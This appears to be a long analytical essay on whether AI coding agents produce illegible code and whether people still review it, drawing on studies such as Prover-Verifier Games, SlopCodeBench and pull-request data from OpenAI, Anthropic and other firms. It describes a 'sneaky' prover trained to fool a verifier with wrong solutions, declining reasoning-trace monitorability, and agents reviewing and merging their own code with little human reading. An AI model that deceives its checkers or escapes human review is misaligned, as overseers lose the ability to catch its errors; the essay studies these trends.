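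The newest model in the study was Sonnet 4.5. One objection raised in *Are LLMs not getting better*, a LessWrong discussion, is that the study omits Opus 4.5 and 4.6, where many users saw a clear jump in quality. METR found weak signs that acceptance by maintainers was improving about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. This difference largely disappears when METR counts only the models that led the field at their release, so it can't support a forecast that the gap between them will keep growing.

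### An experiment that measured a legibility tax

The most direct test of the second premise comes from an older OpenAI paper, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It used school math word problems that have a single numerical answer. A model wrote out a solution step by step, and a program checked the final answer.

The researchers first trained the model with a pass-or-fail reward. It became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. Paid human checkers then had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They were reliable with solutions from the start of training, but slower and more often wrong with those from the trained model, especially on problems the model itself often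 got wrong.

To keep the solutions readable, the researchers set up a game between two models. The "verifier", a much smaller model, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The "prover" wrote the solutions in a randomly assigned role, earning a reward for high verifier scores on correct solutions in the helpful role and on wrong solutions in the sneaky role. In each new round, the researchers retrained the verifier on a mixture that included the latest deceptive solutions, then trained the prover against the improved verifier.

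The sneaky role is included because a verifier that sees only honest mistakes may learn to judge by style. By the later rounds, the prover needed more training to find a wrong solution that fooled the verifier. The helpful solutions became more accurate, and people checked them faster and more reliably. By the end, they were as easy to check as the untrained model's solutions and were correct much more often.

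But the helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax, a term they take from their co-author Jan Leike. In this experiment, at least, the second premise held, because the model that people could check was less accurate than the one that was hard to check.

The size of the verifier mattered too. The game worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller, training became unstable. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have helped. Even so, a developer choosing a language model to grade legibility should not assume that the strongest one available is best.

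There is also reason to expect a smaller tax on code. In the mathematics experiment, the model did its thinking in the same text that people had to check, so a demand for clear writing may have restricted how it could think. Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating the thinking from the text people check. A coding agent can already do this, at least in principle, by trying things out in a messy draft and then tidying the code before it opens the pull request. The tax would then be the time and computing power needed for the tidying, plus any speed the finished program loses.

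But legibility is harder to score in code. Kirchner and colleagues could add 100,000 generated problems to their training data because a program can check a numerical answer. Each FrontierCode task took 40 hours, so creating 100,000 coding tasks with equally careful grading would take four million hours. Unlike a solution to a school problem, a change to the refund code also has to make sense alongside the rest of the shop's software.

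A similar tension affects reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. In September 2026, OpenAI called monitorability a core goal but reported that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability had declined.

### Does billing by the token reward long code?

A developer could have a more direct motive for bloated code. Business customers usually pay by the token, both for what a model reads and for what it writes. Anthropic expects usage-based billing to bring in "the substantial majority of total revenue for the foreseeable future", according to Financial Express. An analyst explains in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that when agents use more tokens per task, customers pay more and Anthropic earns more.

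Unnecessary tokens in a single function cost very little. AllMind lists the price of Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's top models, at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. At those prices, a thousand extra tokens would cost a customer five cents to produce and another cent each time an agent read them, or much less if the system had recently stored them. This could add up across a company running thousands of agents. Anthropic keeps an estimated 85 cents of every dollar after the cost of serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, so extra tokens look profitable.

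But Anthropic currently has more demand than its computing power can meet. If its machines are already busy, padding one customer's code uses capacity that could have produced tokens for another customer at the same price. The company earns nothing extra and annoys the first customer. This disincentive could weaken once the hardware Anthropic has ordered arrives, especially if it arrives before demand grows to match.

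Competition also works against padding. Some organisations have already cut back because of token costs, and Forrester expects Anthropic to put cost efficiency in Claude Code ahead of new capabilities in the near term (*Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*). When confusion over Claude Code's pricing angered users in April, OpenAI engineers publicly mocked Anthropic (Axios, *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown*, 2026). Buyers can also compare how many tokens models use. On FrontierCode, GPT-5.5 scored lower than Opus 4.8 but used as little as a quarter of the tokens.

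Anthropic's recent releases are also hard to reconcile with a strategy of selling as many tokens per task as possible. The company told investors that it had kept its margins even though Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency. However, according to the price list that AllMind quotes, models from Claude 4.7 onwards split text into about 30% more tokens than earlier models, so an identical file would cost about 30% more at the same price per token. There may be technical reasons for the change, but it shows that a developer can charge more without making the code longer.

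Flat-rate plans reverse the incentive. When individual users pay a fixed monthly fee, every extra token they use costs Anthropic money without bringing any in, so the company has a reason to keep their answers short. The analyst in Morningstar's interview expects billing by use to replace subscriptions, which would remove that reason.

But saving tokens does not guarantee legible code. Bailey, in *Evolved antennas, LLM-generated code, and a potential antifuture*, describes a popular instruction that makes a model "talk like a caveman" and is advertised as cutting 65% of tokens. In its own example, an explanation of a fault shrinks from 69 tokens to 19. Bailey worries that the same pressure could make code terse and cryptic, as it was when early computers limited the length of names. His example is an explanation, and he offers no measurements of code. Still, comments and descriptive names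 use tokens too, so a customer who wants the lowest bill might push a model away from the refund function full of needless checks and towards the compressed one-liner.

### When skipping legibility pays

A software organisation has to decide how much legibility is worth to it, whatever its AI supplier does. A simple rule shows what the decision depends on. Skipping legibility pays if

*S* > *n* × *h* × *p*

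where *S* is the number of hours saved now, *n* is the number of later changes to the code, *h* is the extra time each change takes a person because the code is hard to follow, and *p* is the chance that a person will have to read the code at all.

Suppose the shop saves 10 hours by merging the new refund system without making it legible. It expects 8 later changes, each of which would take a person 2 extra hours. If people are certain to make those changes, the shop loses 16 hours later to save 10 now, so making the code legible saves time overall. If there is only a 50% chance that people will have to make them, the expected loss is 8 hours, and skipping legibility saves time. The break-even probability is 62.5%. A shop that counted each later hour as half an hour now would skip legibility even if people were certain to make the changes.

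A careful, far-sighted manager could still put *p* below 62.5% if they believe that agents will handle most future changes, and that estimate will fall as agents improve. A throwaway script with no later changes is not worth polishing. A payment system that the shop will keep for ten years might need far more than 8 changes, which would make legibility worthwhile even if people rarely read the code. With 40 changes, legibility is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 12.5%.

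The rule leaves out some of the harm illegible code can do. It assumes such code adds no work when an agent makes the change, though agents may also work more slowly in a messy codebase. It counts an engineer's two extra hours the same whether they fall on a quiet afternoon or while customers can't pay. Because it counts only hours, it would be a poor way to decide whether people should be able to read the code that evaluates a new model's safety.

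It also assumes that the same organisation saves the 10 hours and loses the 16. That is only partly true for an AI developer deciding what to reward in training, because its customers spend most of the extra hours. Those hours reduce the developer's revenue only if customers realise that the model's code caused them and then switch to a rival whose model writes more readable code.

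## Whether AI-written code is harder to read

Customers have reason to blame a model for those extra hours only if its code is harder to follow than what their own engineers would have written. Comparisons by several research teams show that in single functions, AI-written code tends to be about as simple as human code, or simpler. In programs that agents extend again and again, it becomes more tangled and repetitive than human code usually is. Most of this evidence comes from software that scores code, not from tests with readers.

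### Single functions

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected 787,562 functions in Python, Java and C from about 34,000 open-source projects. They gave each function's written description to three language models, so that each human version could be compared with three AI versions.

The models' versions of the functions were much shorter, averaging 7 lines in Python, 8 in Java and 11 in C, compared with 13, 14 and 26 for the human versions. They also had fewer branches, with an average cyclomatic complexity of 2.2 to 3.3, compared with 3.7 to 6.0 for the human ones.

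Improta and colleagues think the models' code was short largely because it did less. It tended to leave out error handling and unusual cases. A refund function that didn't handle untaxed goods would also be shorter than the clear version, but it would be wrong. The researchers had no practical way to test whether so many functions worked, so the comparison can't show that the models did the same job more simply.

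The AI versions were also more alike. When the researchers replaced all names with placeholders, a simple statistical model could predict the next token of AI-written code more easily than that of human code in all three languages. Code that repeats the same patterns may be quicker to skim, but some of these patterns were bad. In C, an analysis tool flagged 17,435 unused function inputs in the human code and 87,606 in the code from one model, DeepSeek-Coder. Someone who sees a tax rate among a function's inputs will reasonably assume that the function uses it.

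Human code had different weaknesses, such as too much branching in Java. The differences also depended on the language. The models' code triggered more security warnings than human code in Python and Java, but in C, human code had more of the most serious warnings.

The models in the main comparison were old or small. For Python and Java, one of them was GPT-3.5, several generations behind what companies now use. When Improta and colleagues gave 600 of the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, its functions were 99% as long as the human ones in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. They set off 933 defect warnings, compared with 947 for the human versions. The researchers had picked tasks that gave earlier models trouble, so the sample was not random. Even so, it would be a mistake to describe current AI code as half the size of human code.

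Atlassian (2025) also found no meaningful difference on most measures when it compared human code with code from its agent RovoDev, which then ran on GPT-4. The comparison covered 144 real tasks and 250 files in six languages. In TypeScript and Python, the agent's code was slightly longer and scored slightly worse for maintainability. Atlassian sells RovoDev, and it judged readability from line counts, comments and complexity scores, without timing any readers. In normal use, engineers can also correct the agent's plan before it writes any code.

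### Programs that agents keep extending

A function can be clear when an agent first writes it and become messy after repeated changes. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SlopCodeBench* by having agents build programs from scratch and then repeatedly extend their own work. The benchmark has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages, which it calls checkpoints.

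In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later checkpoints add support for JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic corrections, and finally support for Go, Rust and Java. If the agent scattered rules about Python throughout the first version, it will have to rewrite or work around them later. At each checkpoint it sees only the new requirements and its existing code, not the tests.

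Orlanski and colleagues tracked two measures. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they give each function a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total weight that comes from functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has ten functions, each with a complexity of 4, 16 lines and a weight of 16. An agent then adds one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, which weighs 200. Erosion is now 200 out of 360, or 0.56. If the agent had split the same logic into five functions with a complexity of 4 each, erosion would be zero.

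Across 15 models, the agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 open-source Python projects, mostly written by people. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts and 53% of the human projects. Verbosity rose in 75.5% of the attempts and 68% of the human projects, but it rose more than six times as fast per step in the agents' code.

In a typical example from Claude Opus 4.7, the main function of one program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, the function handled seven command-line options with seven copies of the same pair of branches, each easy to read on its own.

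Between the first checkpoint and the last, duplication almost doubled, while the wasteful patterns became barely more frequent. The structure of the code got worse while the style of individual lines stayed about the same, which helps to explain why results look more favourable in studies of single functions.

The comparison with human projects is rough. Nobody gave the 36 problems to human programmers. Each checkpoint adds a whole feature, while the human figures come from up to 30 changes sampled from each project's history, so the steps differ in size. The researchers also based some of the 137 patterns on wasteful code they had seen agents write, so the verbosity score detects agents' habits better than people's.

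An earlier version of the benchmark tested 11 models on 20 problems with 93 checkpoints. In that version, according to Mason in *The Code You're Not Reading*, erosion rose in 80% of attempts and verbosity in nearly 90%. The main result therefore held when the benchmark expanded to more problems and models.

### What happened in real projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar decline outside the laboratory, in open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The researchers searched GitHub for Cursor's settings files and found 806 such projects, most of which had adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted it and compared how both groups changed over time.

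In the first month after adoption, lines added rose three- to fivefold, but the gain was gone after two months. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% and cognitive complexity by 42%, and both stayed high. Duplication showed no clear change, but the tool He and colleagues used usually ignores repeated code shorter than about ten statements, so it could miss many small copies like the seven pairs of branches. This may explain why the result seems to contradict SlopCodeBench.

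Most of the increase came from having more code. When the researchers also accounted for the growth of each codebase, the effect on warnings disappeared, and about 9% extra complexity remained. A newcomer to one of these projects would therefore have a lot more to read, and the code would be somewhat harder to follow than its size alone would suggest.

He and colleagues also estimate that when a project's complexity doubles, the number of lines it adds later falls by about 65%. Rising complexity can't fully explain why the early speed faded, because it would have had to triple to cancel the boost from Cursor. They suspect that many developers got frustrated and stopped using Cursor.

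A settings file shows only that somebody tried Cursor, and some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools. Both problems would tend to hide an effect. The increases were larger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor settings made most of the changes, which makes coincidence less likely. But the models Cursor used at the time are now well out of date.

### Whether newer models write cleaner code

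SlopCodeBench tests several generations of models from the same companies, all with the same instructions. In this table, a checkpoint counts as passed only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints.

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 0.73 | 0.50 | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
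| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 8.2% |
| Human projects | 0.34 | 0.19 | – |

OpenAI's models improved a lot on both measures of structure. Anthropic's scores rose only slightly, and the rise may be noise, since scores varied widely from one checkpoint to the next.

METR's maintainers found the reverse, preferring code from Anthropic's models to code from GPT-5. But they were judging small changes to projects that people had already organised, and GPT-5 is older than any of the OpenAI models in the table. A model can be good at fitting 17 lines into someone else's design and still be bad at designing its own program. That may also be why Anthropic's staff rate Claude's code as roughly equal to human code while Opus 4.7 does so poorly here. They work in an established codebase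 where engineers review what Claude writes.

The newest models in any of these studies are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and both companies have since released stronger ones.

### What happens when someone asks for clean code

The standard instructions in SlopCodeBench tell the agent to implement the specification completely, and then add: "That is all you need to do." A company that cares about its codebase would normally ask for more, so Orlanski and colleagues tried a second set of instructions on three OpenAI models. These told the agent to avoid oversized functions, heavy nesting, unusual defensive checks and comments that a human wouldn't add.

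The instructions had a large effect. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the average for the human projects, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, close to the human average. The other two models also improved, though less. Part of the improvement may be specific to these two scores, because the instructions name some of the things they measure. But an engineer reviewing the code would probably want most of those things too.

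Producing cleaner code raised the cost per checkpoint by about 11% for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and by 25% for GPT-5.4. The number of checkpoints passed, out of 196, fell from 29 to 18 for GPT-5.5 and from 21 to 18 for GPT-5.4, and stayed at 22 for GPT-5.3 Codex.

This looks like a legibility tax in code, similar to the one OpenAI's researchers had measured in mathematics, but the loss in test results is uncertain. The published results show only one run for each of these models and sets of instructions, and one early mistake can make a program fail every later checkpoint. GPT-5.5's drop looks smaller on the tests of core features alone, from 67% of checkpoints passed to 63%. The extra cost is more consistent and appeared in all three models.

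The instructions made the code cleaner at the start, but in most cases it still got worse from one checkpoint to the next at about the same rate as without them. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code ended up better than it began. Instructions to write a plan before coding helped less with structure.

An agent might write better code if a person steps in from time to time. Mason had Claude Code rewrite an old script as about 4,000 lines of Python and barely looked at the result until the main file had reached 2,000 lines. Claude's first repair was superficial, and Mason had to prompt it several times to get a real reorganisation. In another project, Claude had stored a setting as 0 or 1 in a way that would break if anyone added a third option. It corrected the code at once, but only after Mason had read it, pointed to the lines and asked whether there was a better way.

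### Commercial pressure or imperfect models

AI-written code may be messy because the model cannot yet do better, so messiness alone does not show that anyone gave up legibility for money. Supporting the commercial explanation requires cases where clearer code was available and someone gained by going without it.

The experiment with the cleaner instructions provides the closest evidence. GPT-5.5 produced a much simpler structure without retraining, so its usual code was more complex than it had to be. The simpler structure cost more money and may have reduced the number of correct results. A manager who is responsible for the monthly AI bill or the number of finished features therefore has a reason to leave those instructions out, as expected under the second premise.

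Other findings can be explained without commercial pressure. The agents' code kept deteriorating even when they were asked for quality, which suggests a limit on what the models can do. Unused inputs don't help code pass tests, and it is hard to see who would profit from them. Code also became more complex in the projects that adopted Cursor, which were open source. Half of them had three contributors or fewer, so many probably had no revenue to protect. This counts against commercial pressure on the projects as the cause, but it doesn't rule out pressure on the companies that trained the models they used.

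Among OpenAI's models, erosion of code structure fell by a third while the share of checkpoints passed rose by half. Anthropic competes for the same customers and made no such progress. If competition forced AI developers to trade structure for test scores, erosion should have risen with the scores. Commercial pressure evidently leaves developers some room to choose, or at least other factors affect whether their models write cleaner code.

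Claude Code's own source code is harder to interpret as evidence. Its roughly 500,000 lines leaked in early 2026, and Mason collects the reactions of people who read them. Some admired parts of the design, but the code also included an image-shrinking routine with 22 places where it might compress the same image again. Mason concludes that Anthropic put speed ahead of structure. That would fit a company growing as fast as Anthropic, but we can't tell from the code whether its engineers knew it was messy and accepted that, or never noticed.

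To tell these apart, researchers would have to study what people choose when they know that cleaner code is available and what they would have to give up to get it. Atlassian's survey of 118 practitioners gives a hint. Of those who answered, 81% said readability was still crucial now that language models write code, and lack of time was the biggest obstacle to improving it.

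## Whether people have stopped reading the code

Lack of time also led a team at OpenAI to stop requiring anyone to read its code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write everything, including the tests and documentation. After five months the repository held about a million lines. The team had grown from three engineers to seven and had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product, and some people outside the company were testing an early version.

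### Why the team made review optional

An engineer on the team describes a task and Codex carries it out. Codex then reviews its own change, requests reviews from other agents, and revises it until they approve. People "may review pull requests, but aren't required to", and agents often merge their own work.

Lopopolo defends this policy by arguing that agents produce code far faster than people can check it, so mistakes are easy to correct but waiting for a person holds up a lot of work. He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team that produced code slowly. But being able to correct a mistake easily only helps if somebody notices it before it does much harm. That is more likely when an internal app crashes than when a shop has been refunding too little tax for three months.

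The team also changed who the code is for, with a repository that Lopopolo describes as "optimized first for Codex's legibility". Engineers wrote down in the repository what they had agreed in chat threads or already knew, because Codex can't use information it can't find. They chose well-established technologies, which agents tend to handle better, and set strict rules about which parts of the program may depend on which. Most of this would also help a new engineer, but Lopopolo accepts code that people would have written differently, as long as it is correct, maintainable and legible to future agents.

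Codex also copies whatever patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones. For a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop", and still couldn't keep up. So it wrote a set of "golden principles" into the repository. These include using shared code instead of writing a new helper each time, and checking the format of incoming data instead of guessing it. Programs enforce other rules, such as limits on file size, and their error messages include instructions for the agent on how to fix the problem. Agents now search for violations in the background and open small pull requests to correct them. Lopopolo says a person can review most of these in under a minute.

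The Friday clean-ups are evidence against the third premise, that the problems caused by illegible code appear late or affect other people. This team ran into the problems itself within months and noticed them. But it had agents tidy the code, so people still didn't have to read it.

Lopopolo says the team doesn't know where human judgement helps most, how well the structure of such a codebase will hold up over years, or how the system will change as models improve. Five months is a short time in the life of a software product. OpenAI also sells Codex, so it has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

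In April 2026 the Latent Space podcast episode *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires* went further. Its headline claims "0% human review", and its introduction says that no human reviewed the code before it was merged. In the interview, however, Lopopolo says that *most* human review now happens after merging, when he reads a sample of the code to see where the agents are struggling. He also describes an agent passing a pull request to a person, who either accepts it or has the agent start again from scratch, so people evidently still looked at some changes before merging. A person also decides when to prepare a release and approves a basic test of the app before it goes out, but neither requires reading code.

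Much of the million lines is therefore probably unread code, meaning code put into use without anyone reading it. Revenue is less clearly the reason. Lopopolo's team develops products that let businesses use agents, and he banned himself from writing code to find out whether an agent could do his whole job. He told Latent Space that for the first month and a half, this was ten times slower than doing the work himself. A manager who cared only about the next quarter would be unlikely to accept that. The project began as an experiment with a commercial purpose, and review became optional once the engineers ran out of time for it. Lopopolo also stresses that the repository was new and that other teams shouldn't expect the same results.

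### How long it would take to read everything

Five months contain about 105 working days, so a million lines is roughly 9,500 lines a day. Three engineers sharing the reading equally would each have to read about 3,200 lines a day, which takes 8 hours at 400 lines an hour. Seven engineers would each need 3.4 hours.

The rate of 400 lines an hour is an assumption. It allows nine seconds per line, or about a minute for the clear version of the refund function. That seems reasonable for simple code but fast for code that depends on many other files. This table shows how many hours an engineer would spend reading code each day at different rates.

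| Lines per hour | Three engineers | Seven engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15.9 | 6.8 |
| 400 | 7.9 | 3.4 |
| 800 | 4.0 | 1.7 |

The team actually had between three and seven people for much of this time. Lopopolo gives an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, which implies about 430 days of engineers' work in total. If those are working days, reading at 400 lines an hour would have taken each engineer just under 6 hours a day.

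The calculation may overstate the work, because the million lines include documentation and settings that might need only a glance. It may also understate the work, because it leaves out everything that agents wrote and later replaced. And it assumes that one reader per line is enough and that people can read code for hours without losing concentration.

Even so, three engineers could not have read everything and also done the rest of their jobs. Seven might have managed it by spending nearly half of each day reading. By January, according to Lopopolo, each engineer was completing 5 to 10 pull requests a day. If these still averaged about 670 lines, one engineer's daily output would have taken 8 to 17 hours to read.

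These hours depend on the pace of work, which the team chose. It could have kept reading the code by merging fewer changes, but one of its aims was to find out how fast agents could go. A company that says it has no capacity for review may likewise have chosen to produce more code than it can read.

### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

OpenAI's product was still in testing, but unread code has also reached finished products. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that was not yet on sale for much of the rewrite.

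The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner ran four groups of 16 Claude agents in parallel to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in about two days. Each set of changes went through two adversarial reviews, meant to find reasons to reject it. At first none of the new code compiled, meaning it couldn't be turned into a running program. Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing roughly 1,600 errors.

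The rewrite took 11 days and produced a pull request that added more than a million lines. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Sumner as saying he spent most of those days monitoring the agents, reading their outputs by hand to check for problems, and having Claude adjust the process. But he can't have read most of the code, since someone reading 400 lines an hour for eleven eight-hour days would get through about 35,000 lines, or 3.5% of the total. Sumner relied on the adversarial reviews and on a test suite with a million checks that works whatever language Bun is written in.

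Not reading the code is easier to justify when it is a translation. People had already designed the program, and Sumner was struck by how closely the Rust code matched the Zig original. Someone who knew the old version would have a good idea of where to look in the new one, an advantage nobody had with OpenAI's million lines.

The rewritten Bun soon went into production. On 19 July 2026, Willison found the names of 563 Rust files inside the Claude Code program on his computer and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices. Sumner had started the rewrite to try out a new model and hadn't expected it to work. He decided to merge it after a large share of the tests passed within a few days. Curiosity is therefore a better explanation than revenue for why he started, although Anthropic benefits when its unreleased model does something impressive. Reading all the new code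 would have taken far longer than the rewrite, so requiring it would have removed most of the reason for using agents.

### Who reads the code at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, an advertisement for an AI review product, reports that the company's code output per engineer has tripled in a year and that review has become a bottleneck. Customers report the same problem and say that reviewers skim many pull requests. The product uses several agents to look for faults in each change, and Anthropic runs it on nearly all of its own pull requests. By June 2026 an automated reviewer was checking every proposed change, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*.

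Anthropic says that 54% of its pull requests now receive substantive review comments, up from 16%. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* attributes the earlier comments to human reviewers, while the new figure includes comments from agents, so the increase does not mean that people are reading more closely. If anything, it suggests that human reviewers had been missing problems. The agents found something to report in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the agents' findings as wrong, though they didn't necessarily confirm the rest.

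None of these figures measures how often a person reads a change before it is merged, but remarks by a few people at AI companies suggest that this is becoming less common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. Cherny puts Anthropic on the third step, where automatic reviews act as guardrails and people step in only for exceptions, and says it is moving towards the fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents itself. The paper also quotes two OpenAI researchers. Daniel Selsam says that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore", and another, who posts under the name roon, thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. These people may not be typical of their companies, and researchers' experimental code often gets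 less review than code for customers.

Bodkin and colleagues point out that no leading AI developer publishes figures on how well its staff understand what agents produce. Anthropic does report that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, but its definition of "leads" only requires the person in charge to supervise, correct and approve the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to an independent expert at short notice, without help from AI. A failure would delay any release that depends on the work. The audits could cover a random sample of projects. If staff would fail on a quarter of all projects, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. No developer has tried such audits yet.

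At Anthropic, it is hard to separate limited reviewer capacity from revenue as a motive for speeding up code review. The company has warned that human review will become the bottleneck to AI development if people can't keep up with Claude. Because Anthropic earns its money from new models, delays in review also reduce its income, so a manager might want faster reviews for both reasons.

### A company that set out to double its output

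Outside the AI laboratories, one company's records show in detail how review changed. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the firm's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. Hao He also led the earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor.

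The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

Because the company was also growing, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The approximate share of pull requests that got each kind of review changed as follows.

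| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | 50% | 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, so more reviews were skipped. The table is less clear about whether reviews also became shallower, with people approving changes without looking at them closely, because a reviewer who approves without comment may have read good code carefully and had nothing to add. But the share approved without comment stayed the same while the share reviewed with comments nearly halved, so approvals without comment made up a larger part of the remaining human review.

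People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests, but the company had many more of them, about 310 in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025. If the shares in the table apply to these totals, the number that people reviewed rose from about 89 to about 211, and the number they commented on rose from about 39 to about 65. Reviewers were therefore doing much more work, but the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed also rose, from about 11 to about 99.

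Reviewers don't seem to have given AI-written code less attention than other code. Among changes of similar size by the same person in the same month, those with an AI label were just as likely to get a human review as those without one. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. People apparently read less of the code because there was so much more of it. Reviewers may have lacked the capacity to keep up, but the company had also set a target for pull requests and none for how carefully people reviewed them.

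He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. The share of pull requests merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers regard as essentially flat. But approval is weaker evidence of quality once human or automated reviewers have become more lenient. He and colleagues also warn that their measures miss many defects, service failures and later maintenance problems.

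The case supports the first and third premises fairly well. The company guided its decisions by a number that counted the extra pull requests but not the loss of review. The case doesn't prove that the target caused that loss. Output barely changed when the company announced the target, and rose mainly as individual developers started using AI and got used to it, so the same thing might have happened without a target. The number also had no direct connection to revenue, and the company had unusually good conditions, with no limit on its engineers' AI use.

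It also shows why surveys like LeadDev's can make human review look more thorough than it is. An engineer at this company could truthfully say that people still check most AI-written code, since 68% of pull requests is a majority, even though only 21% received a written comment.

Assembled, which also sells customer-support software, is a smaller example of a company choosing which changes can skip human review. It found that its reviewers couldn't keep up with its agents. Its *Code review bottlenecks* describes an automated reviewer that approves low-risk pull requests by itself. The company then merged 2.4 times as many pull requests as before it used agents, and 3.5 times as many large ones, even though the automated reviewer generally left large ones to people.

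That might mean engineers who no longer had to read small changes had more time for the big ones. Or they may have been approving big changes faster and less carefully. Assembled's self-reported figures don't show which. If the first explanation is right, engineers may need to leave some code unread to have time to read the rest properly.

### Open-source projects

In open-source software, where anyone can see how a project handles a pull request, the evidence conflicts. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else. There may often have been nobody else to ask, because many open-source projects, like those in the Cursor study, have only a few contributors.

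In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that human review of agents' pull requests had recovered. They collected the full histories of public GitHub projects that used agents. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for pull requests written by people. The people running these projects seem to have let agents' work through unchecked at first, then changed their minds.

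Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a reviewer. If a developer asks an agent to fix some code and then reads the result, researchers could count that as an independent review of the agent's work or as an author checking their own. In the GitHub data, 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent. The matching figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Depending on how researchers classify that developer, agents' code gets either more independent review than human code or less.

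People may also read AI-written code more closely than human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments on average than human ones, although projects merged them faster.

Bodkin and colleagues provide the best evidence that reviews have become shallower. They studied 224 organisations that develop AI in the open or have notable AI projects, and compared early 2024 with the period from late 2025 to June 2026. The share of pull requests with a human review stayed at about 80% where there was no detectable AI use. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower where AI use was detected, but this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. However, human review fell from about half to less than 30% among accounts that submit hundreds of pull requests with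 automated tools.

But reviewers wrote far fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026, comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% for the others. Over the same period, the amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted grew to 2.83 times its earlier level. If reviewers had written the same number of comments while the code grew that much, the rate would have fallen to about 35%. The comparison is rough, because the growth figure describes a typical contributor while the comment rates pool all pull requests. Still, the drop is about what we would expect if people had a fixed amount of attention and spread it over more code.

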